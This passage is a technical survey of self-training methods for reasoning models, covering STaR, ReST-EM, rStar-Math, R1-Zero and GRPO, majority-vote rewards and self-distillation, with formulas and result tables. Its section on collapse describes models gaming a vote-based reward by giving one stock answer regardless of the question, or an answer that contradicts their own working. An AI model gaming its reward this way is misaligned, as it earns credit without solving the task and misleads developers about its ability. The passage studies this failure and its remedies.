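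In their experiments, sampling several varied attempts per question to collect more rationales made the model worse, because more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the written steps gradually became meaningless. Later researchers found that this kind of sampling improved stronger models.

### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Google's PaLM 2 models, which were far more capable than GPT-J. In the paper's method, ReST-EM, the model generates 32 solutions for each MATH training problem, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a programming collection. The researchers checked the solutions against an answer key and the programs against test cases. They kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated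 the cycle.

They left out rationalization because in early trials it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Random sampling, which had failed with GPT-J, worked well. PaLM 2's greater ability may explain the difference, since a stronger model's right answers are more likely to come from sound steps.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step reweights the model's solutions by their reward r, which is 1 or 0:

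q(solution | problem) ∝ r · P(solution | problem)

The second step trains the model to match q. Suppose a model writes three different solutions to a problem with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and only the first two are right. Then q gives them probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A model that learned q perfectly would always solve this problem, so a second round of training on it would add nothing. Later rounds can therefore help mainly by adding problems that the model could not solve before, or by correcting what it learned imperfectly the first time.

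On MATH, Singh and colleagues raised their largest model's accuracy by about six points, to 41.9%, after three rounds. When they instead collected three times as many solutions in a single round, accuracy reached 40.3%. On APPS, nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and the second made the model worse on new problems while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. They suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied less than a third as many problems as MATH.

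The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones, even with the same number of examples. Singh and colleagues compared the two on about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved, using either one human solution or one randomly chosen correct model solution per problem. Chandra and colleagues later found a similar advantage for traces that are familiar to the student.

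Self-training removed the need for a teacher in this experiment, but a stronger model's solutions still gave better results. The smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from several correct solutions per problem from the largest PaLM 2 model than from its own correct solutions. Singh and colleagues think this is because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

### rStar-Math and its first teacher

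In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced simple sampling with a search through partial solutions. According to the abstract, they achieved their result "without distillation from superior models". They collected 747,000 problems with answers, and their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and mathematical pretraining.

The search technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from programs that play Go. At each point in a solution, the model proposes several possible next steps, each with a piece of Python code. The system discards steps whose code does not run. It then follows the step with the highest value of

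Q + c · √(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the step's average score so far, N is how often the search has tried the step, N_parent is how often it has reached the point before it, and c is a constant. The second term favors steps that the search has rarely tried. When a path ends, every step on it receives +1 if the final answer matches the key and −1 if it does not. A step that led to six right and two wrong answers thus has an average score of (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.

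From the solutions that reach the right answer, the researchers select the two with the highest average step scores for each problem and fine-tune the model on them. They also use the scores to train a second model, the process preference model, to score good steps above bad ones. It learns from pairs of steps, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, that follow the same partial solution. This model guides the search from the third round on.

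| Round | Author of the traces | Training problems solved (%) | Olympiad-level ones solved (%) | Trained 7B model on MATH (%) | On AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 60.2 | 21.0 | 69.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 7B model from round 1 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 73.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7B model from round 2 | 77.9 | 62.2 | 75.8 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 7B model from round 3 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 26.7 |

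The first round of training contradicts the abstract because it is, by any ordinary definition, distillation from a superior model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has 236 billion parameters and scored far higher on MATH, at 75.3%. This round accounts for 11 of the 20 points that the small model gained on MATH. GPT-4 also contributed extra competition problems and their answers. Many of these problems turned out to be unsolvable or to have wrong answers, so Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each one ten times and kept those on which at least three solutions agreed.

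The claim is fair for the later rounds. After round 1 no larger model wrote any traces, and by round 3 the small model had passed its first teacher on MATH and on AIME, where the teacher scored 13.3%. The teacher's ability therefore did not limit the small model's. On GSM8K, however, the small model ended at 89.7%, below both its teacher (94.9%) and its own score before training (91.6%).

The better-known scores of 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME come from running the search at test time, with the preference model choosing among 64 attempts per problem. Three other small models in the paper skipped the four rounds and trained instead on the final traces of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they too had a teacher.

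Checking individual steps seems to have helped. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on different sets of correct solutions written by the round 3 model. Randomly chosen solutions gave 72.4% on MATH, solutions ranked by a model that judges only complete answers gave 73.4%, and solutions from the search gave 78.4%. Fine-tuning on an open set of solutions written by GPT-4 gave 69.6%, but that set also covered different problems.

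*DeepSeek-R1* describes a less successful attempt at the same kind of search. The DeepSeek researchers found that text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and that limiting the choices could trap the search in mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a model that could score partial solutions well enough for the system to keep improving, and they chose a simpler method.

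### The case for dropping written solutions altogether

Written solutions usually leave out how someone found them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one point of a finite set and rotates until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes only a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem.

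According to Xiang and colleagues, many contestants tried standard tools that led nowhere, while the successful ones experimented with drawings until they saw the pattern. The published solution leaves out this exploration, and its first step makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest. Such texts teach a model what finished solutions look like but show little of the search behind them. The model's own attempts can include failed approaches and corrections, and training can reinforce these when the attempt eventually succeeds.

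The DeepSeek researchers give a similar reason for skipping SFT on human solutions, which they say often leave out reflection and checking. They built R1-Zero, the first version of their reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The prompt contained no worked examples, only an instruction to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part.

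### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, each scored by the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer matched the key or the program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between the required markers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers did not use a trained model to judge reasoning tasks because R1-Zero might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

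An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turned these rewards into updates. It first compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero.

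Training then changes the model to increase

J = average over the attempts of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D.

ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The product ρᵢAᵢ grows when good attempts become more probable and bad ones less so. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one set of attempts can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for instance, making a right attempt more than 1.2 times as probable as before brings no further benefit. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β weights this penalty. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

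STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong attempts, while GRPO trains the model to make them less probable. GRPO also updates the model after every small batch, so the model soon learns from attempts by an improved version of itself. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, also does both, but it needs a second model of similar size to predict the reward, where GRPO uses the group's average reward.

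R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. (The first version of the paper reported 71.0%.) A majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also scored 88.1% on China's 2024 national high school olympiad, which took place after its pretraining data cutoff, so leaked solutions are an unlikely explanation for the gains. The run used 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

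R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. Some of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

R1-Zero shows that a developer can fine-tune a model without reasoning traces written by people or other models, but its base model had already learned from such traces in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers say they did not add those answers on purpose. They think this pretraining data enabled the base model to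 produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then sort.

### The starting problem

All these methods depend on the model already getting some answers right. The table applies the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, to a range of success rates p. Each entry is the expected share of problems with that success rate for which the model finds a correct trace in k attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
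|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 9.7% |

With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 5% of the time finds a correct trace for about 96% of the problems, while one that succeeds 0.01% of the time finds one for about 0.6%. The weaker model would need almost 33,000 attempts per problem to reach 96%. Lucky guesses are also a bigger problem for the weaker model, because right answers with wrong reasoning can outnumber its real successes even when they are rare.

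Zelikman and colleagues tried GPT-2 before the stronger GPT-J, but it could not begin to learn from its own attempts, even on addition. The DeepSeek researchers had the same problem with two early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning made these models' answers longer and more repetitive without meaningfully improving their AIME scores, but models of 32 billion parameters and above did improve.

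Size is only part of the explanation, though. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a successful run with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. After training, it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 one, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned in the usual way. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first of the new reasoning models, so it could not have learned from that model's traces. Success seems to depend on how often the base model can already solve the training problems, and suitable pretraining can raise that rate in a small model.

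Developers can also make the model more likely to reach a correct answer. STaR's hints do this by giving the model the answer, but they also lead to more unsound reasoning. Training can also start with easier problems, as when GPT-J learned short sums before long ones. Guan and colleagues ran up to 128 more search paths on each problem their model had failed. Together with repeated searches from new random starts, this helped raise the share of olympiad-level problems solved from 62% to 81%.

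Searching step by step can save even more. Suppose a solution requires four decisions and the model gets each right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If the developer could recognize a right decision as soon as the model made it, the model would need an average of ten tries per decision, or 40 in all. But in rStar-Math's early rounds, the scores came only from final answers. Until one path reaches the right answer, every step has the same score of −1, which gives the search little guidance. The preference model helps because it applies what it learned from other problems, but it can learn only from problems that the system has already solved some of the time.

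The most direct remedy is to train on a few thousand correct solutions from a stronger model. Guan and colleagues in effect did this on a much larger scale in round 1.

### Calibration and other costs

Training only on successes may leave a model overconfident. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EPICAR* by running three rounds of STaR on MATH and then asking each model whether its answers were correct. They used the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that group is 30 points.

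| Model | Accuracy before STaR (%) | After (%) | Calibration error before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 41.4 | 38.2 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 9.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 45.9 | 49.5 | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3 1B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3 3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 49.4 |

Yeom and colleagues report that self-training makes calibration substantially worse, but their results clearly support this for only one model, Qwen-3 4B. The larger Qwen model became more accurate and slightly better calibrated. The Llama models hardly changed in accuracy, so they are little help in judging how successful self-training affects confidence.

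Their remedy also uses the failed attempts. The model still trains on its correct solutions, but it also learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given attempt is right. This cut the calibration error to 13.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 13.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and both were slightly more accurate than with STaR. For the smallest Qwen model, the calibration error rose to 29.7.

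Skipping SFT left R1-Zero worse at following instructions about format. It scored 46.6% on a test of this skill, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Its reasoning was also hard to read. The released model, R1, went through further stages of training that included supervised examples.

### What the methods still take from outside

Answer keys are cheaper to produce than traces, but they can contain errors and still require human work. After four rounds, Guan and colleagues examined 20 of the problems their system still could not solve and found that the key was wrong for 19. Some of R1's programming problems had no public official tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write tests. The researchers then used correct programs submitted by people to remove faulty tests, and incorrect ones to find tests that caught mistakes. They left mathematical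 proofs out of the training problems because they had no reliable way to check them.

The table shows what each method took from people or other models apart from its starting model.

| Method | Problems and answers | Example traces | Check during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Existing datasets written by people; program-generated sums | Ten rationales in the prompt for CommonsenseQA, ten for each length of sum | Answer key, which also supplied the hints |
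| ReST-EM | Existing datasets written by people | A few worked solutions in the prompt | Answer key or test cases |
| rStar-Math | Public datasets, plus problems and answers from GPT-4 | All round 1 traces, from a 236-billion-parameter model | Answer key, and whether each step's code runs |
| R1-Zero | Exam and contest questions, puzzles and other problems with checkable answers | None in fine-tuning, though many in the base model's pretraining text | Answer key, test cases and a format rule |

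## Training without a teacher or an answer key

An answer key exists only for problems someone has already solved. To train a model on other problems, a developer needs another way to decide which attempts to reinforce. Researchers have tried rewarding answers the model gives often, running code the model wrote, and showing the model extra information during training that it will not have later. Models trained in these ways often improve quickly, especially in mathematics, but the gains can reverse as training continues or disappear on new problems.

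### Agreement among attempts

When a model solves the same problem several times, its most common answer is usually more reliable than the answer from a single attempt. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) used this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* to train a model with 540 billion parameters on questions without known answers. They sampled several solutions per question and fine-tuned the model on those that reached the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

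How much a vote helps depends on how often the model is right and on whether its wrong attempts agree with each other. Suppose each of five attempts is right 60% of the time, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. The majority is right if at least three attempts are, which has a probability of

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the vote a 32% chance of being right, which is worse than a single attempt. The table adds two other cases and counts ties as wrong.

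| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote of 5, wrong attempts agree | Vote of 65, wrong attempts agree | Vote of 5, wrong attempts all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% | 91% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% | 66% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons the majority answer can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance because the sample is small. Sampling more attempts fixes only the second problem. When the most probable answer is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to win, as in the table's second row.

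*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", uses the vote to set rewards in reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 64 times, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The GRPO algorithm then uses these rewards to update the model. The researchers trained on the questions of each test, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions.

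| Model | AIME 2024 before (%) | After (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |

These scores are not comparable with ordinary test scores, because the models had trained on the test questions. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it had not trained on, so it had learned more than a set of answers. Training brought most models little improvement on graduate-level science questions and slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

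### Why the student can do better than the vote

Before training, a majority vote over 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems. After training on answers chosen by such votes, the model's average accuracy on single attempts was well above that. If training only taught the model to repeat its majority answers, its accuracy should have stopped at about 66%.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way training combines many questions in each update. All the questions change the same parameters, and at normal batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. A wrong vote on one question therefore matters little unless wrong votes on other questions push the parameters in the same direction.

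In an idealized batch of 256 questions, each question's vote pushes with a strength of 1. The 192 right votes all push in the same direction, so they add up to 192. The 64 wrong votes push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so they add up to only about √64 = 8.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took an answer key, flipped some of the right-or-wrong judgments and measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the original one. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the judgments at random left it at about 1, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, the update pointed away from the original direction. Errors that follow a pattern are far more harmful than random ones, so voting should work worst where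 a model has a misconception that affects many questions.

Training with an answer key still produced a better model than training with votes. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions for 20 updates, one with votes and one with known answers. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with the key. The accuracy of the majority answer across 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. Training on votes mostly made the model more consistent, but it also corrected 13 of the 66 wrong majorities among the test's hardest problems.

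Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are known to improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Some of the gains may therefore have come mostly from practice in writing and finishing solutions rather than from the votes.

### Collapse onto one answer

Rewarding agreement also lets a model get the highest possible reward without solving the problems. If it gives the same answer to every question, its answers to each question always agree.

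In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the majority vote among its own 32 attempts at each question in place of an answer key. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy roughly matched that of a copy trained with the key. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as with the key for the first 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by one stock answer, almost regardless of the question. The model also collapsed when trained for more than two passes on MATH, an easier set.

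In another case, the model still produced correct working, but its final answer didn't match it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 updates of vote-based training on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. This answer earned the full reward because all the model's other attempts also ended in 0.

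Even without such a shortcut, the method reinforces whatever answer is already most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that as training on a question continues, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. This is the sharpening described in the section on theory.

Test-time training may have avoided collapse because the tests were small. Shafayat and colleagues found that on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, the model soon settled on one answer per question. Once all attempts at a question agree, further training on it no longer changes the model. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which attempts disagree, so training continues and increasingly favors a stock answer given regardless of the question.

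The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to locate the peak, although this requires a small answer key. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse without needing any known answers.

A third remedy was to collect all the votes from the original model before training, so it could no longer change its own targets. In their experiment, this kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model reproduced much less of the update that an answer key would give, even though they were nearly as accurate. The first result is more direct evidence about final accuracy, but each comes from a single model.

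Other methods check the votes or make them harder to manipulate. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that adding rephrased versions of the questions kept accuracy stable where it fell sharply under ordinary voting. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes treating an answer as right only when a strong majority agrees on it, and using some of the remaining answers as examples of what to avoid. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool as a supervisor to check answers before the vote, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes round after round.

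### Slow reasoning as a teacher of fast reasoning

A model is often more accurate when it writes out its steps than when it answers directly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* presents SECToR, a method that uses this difference to train a model. The model solves addition problems step by step, then learns to give the same answers directly. Once it can do so, it can use these sums as single steps in longer sums, and the cycle repeats.

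The model began with supervised training on adding numbers of up to six digits. It then taught itself to add numbers of up to 29 digits without seeing any more correct answers. The paper compares this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves and then trains itself to choose the resulting move without the search.

Addition suits this method unusually well. Every long sum breaks into shorter ones, and the same procedure works at any length, so the initial examples already contain everything needed to solve longer sums. Errors can still build up, because each round can repeat mistakes from the one before. Competition mathematics has no comparable progression from easy to hard problems, because a harder problem often requires an idea that does not appear in the easier ones.

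### Problems that the model writes

Some systems also do without a supplied set of problems. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, a language model writes programming problems of suitable difficulty, tries to solve them, and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. Shafayat and colleagues note that a code executor validates the solutions by running the programs.

Running code can replace an answer key. If a model writes a problem that consists of predicting what a short program prints for a certain input, running the program gives the correct answer even when the model's prediction is wrong. This makes it possible to produce an unlimited supply of checkable problems with very little effort. But running a program shows only what it does, not whether the problem is worth practicing on or whether the program meets a request written in ordinary English.

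Do, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, measured how often such data are sound. A language model wrote questions about tables from Wikipedia, each with a database query that computed the answer. The researchers kept a question only if a separately generated Python program gave the same answer, but the query and the program can both run without errors and still be based on a misreading of the question or the table. When the researchers reviewed 250 of the more complex questions by hand, 209 needed no changes, 19 needed corrections and 22 were too flawed to keep.

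Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 922 of these questions raised its average score on five tests of reasoning over long documents from 36.9% to 43.1%, at its low reasoning setting. But this training still relied on a teacher, because a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had written the traces.

Ordinary mathematics questions have no program to run as a check, so when a model writes its own questions, it usually answers each one several times and the most common answer is treated as correct. Wilson and colleagues cite R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a model that generates its own tasks and learns from majority answers. Crescent, the method in *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also has a model write questions, then removes near-duplicates and selects answers by majority vote. Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning the model on these questions and answers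 improved its mathematical reasoning. Such a model can still write a flawed question, or its most common answer to a good question can be wrong.

### The same model with more information

A student model without a better teacher can still learn through self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a relevant document, a worked solution or an error message. This information usually makes the teacher more accurate than the student, and training moves the student toward what the teacher would write.

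In the on-policy version, the student writes an attempt and the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position. The loss is

L = Σ KL( P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ), summed over the tokens of the attempt.

Here x is the question, y is the attempt and c is the extra information. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed and adjusts only the student's.

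*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) used documents as the extra information. The teacher and student were both Qwen3-4B-Base, but only the teacher was given the passage behind each mathematics question. On the training questions, the teacher was right 70.1% of the time and the student 35.8%. The teacher wrote eight traces per question. If at least four reached the same answer, the student trained on those traces. Otherwise, the method skipped the question.

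| Training | Held-out questions (%) | Average of four public mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 20.2 |
| Teacher's answers only, without traces | 12.0 or 10.0 | 16.2 or 17.1 |
| Teacher's traces, without the agreement check | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| GATES | 62.0 | 35.4 |

Of the two figures for answer-only training, the first is without the document in the prompt and the second is with it. They add to the evidence that traces matter, since training on bare answers badly damaged the model.

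The evidence for the agreement check is weaker. The held-out test had only 50 questions, so the advantage of 62% over 54% is a difference of four questions, and the gain on the public tests was three points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model, also wrote all the questions and the answers used for the held-out test. When the 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own questions, the standard version of GATES averaged 29.8% on the public tests instead of 35.4%. Adding a reward for final answers raised the 29.8% average to 38.3%.

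The extra information can also come from the model's own earlier work. In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the teacher similar questions that the model has already answered with confidence. They then train on the questions where these examples change the teacher's answer most. Across four models, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 points on 500 new questions. For one of the four, training on all the generated data worked slightly better than training on only the selected questions.

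### Feedback from the environment

SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), uses the results of an attempt as the extra information. After a program fails, the teacher receives the error message or the failed test and processes the attempt again. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher receives that too.

Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a request for all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a Python function that ends its range at n + 1, which includes n, and the feedback is not to include n. Before the feedback, the model might give a probability of 0.9 to continuing with "+ 1" after n and 0.1 to closing the bracket there. With the feedback in its prompt, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.8. SDPO scores each choice by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

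- continuing with "+ 1": log(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ −1.5
- closing the bracket: log(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 2.1

Training thus corrects the exact place where the program went wrong. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative score.

The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, so it can improve as the student does, and the student isn't limited by a fixed teacher. In the paper's experiments on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. With SDPO, the model can also learn before any attempt succeeds, because the error messages from failed attempts are informative. On very hard problems, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

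None of this works without accurate feedback from the environment. In programming, the compiler and the tests provide it. The paper's science experiments relied on an answer key, because the only feedback was whether an answer was right. SDPO then used the successful attempts to correct the failed ones.

### Whether the gains carry over to new problems

The programming result also has a flaw. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that the model trained with SDPO was tested on the same LiveCodeBench problems it was trained on, with only some of the test cases held back. They repeated the experiment with half the problems reserved for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 updates.

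| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had taught the models to solve the training problems properly, since their programs passed tests the models had not seen, but they did not get better at programming in general. Similarly, Qwen3-8B models trained with SDPO on one of four sciences did about as well in that subject as those trained with GRPO, but their scores in the other subjects and in using software tools fell by an average of 7 to 17 points. With GRPO, those scores rose by about a point.

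One possible cause is that a teacher that has the solution does not need to reason much. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different amounts of help on 100 problems that it sometimes solved. They counted how many times it used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe".

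| Help in the prompt | Right answers (%) | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 183 |
| Final write-up of a correct solution | 78 | 12,036 | 160 |
| Correct solution with its full reasoning trace | 98 | 1,873 | 9 |

They then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view. The first set lowered its score on the 2024 AIME only from 54.8% to 51.0%, while the second lowered it to 20.2%. The second set had taught the model to write with a confidence that it could justify only if it already knew the solution.

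The two sets also differed greatly in length, so doubt may not be the whole explanation. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim, Luo and colleagues penalized the ten words during ordinary GRPO training. Accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO, and responses again became shorter. The result supports their explanation but does not fully separate the effects of doubt and length.

Their account may also explain why SDPO did well in chemistry. That dataset has only six main types of question, so a model can learn a short routine for each. When the researchers trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly raised accuracy on those problems and made the solutions up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even in training, and the model did worse on new competition problems than it had before.

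Updating the teacher along with the student made the problem worse in these experiments. As the student became more confident, so did the next version of the teacher, which was based on it. Keeping the teacher fixed at the original model reduced the damage, but it also meant the teacher could not improve during training.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether the extra information explained the gains of another method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). In OPSD, the teacher sees a reference solution and runs in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student runs with this mode off. The researchers varied the teacher's two advantages separately and tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking still off, on three mathematics competitions.

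| Teacher during training | Student's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3 |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 33.1 |
| Thinking on, solution to a different problem | 33.2 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 44.6 |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 19.5 |

Giving the teacher the correct solution helped the student no more than giving it an irrelevant one, and the student did best when the teacher had no solution. The student picked up the habit of reasoning at length, which Qwen's developers had already trained into the model's thinking mode.

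## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

A developer who has both a stronger model to copy and problems with known answers can fine-tune a model on the stronger model's traces or train it on its own attempts with reinforcement learning (RL). In direct comparisons, copying usually gives a small model higher accuracy for much less computation, but the stronger model often got its ability from RL. Which method works better on new kinds of problems depends on the data and the length of training. Developers also combine the two, most simply by fine-tuning on traces first and then using RL.

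### DeepSeek's test on one base model

*DeepSeek-R1* reports two ways of training the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers trained one copy with RL alone, as they had for R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. They fine-tuned another on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and used no RL.

| Test | RL on its own attempts (%) | SFT on R1's examples (%) |
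|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

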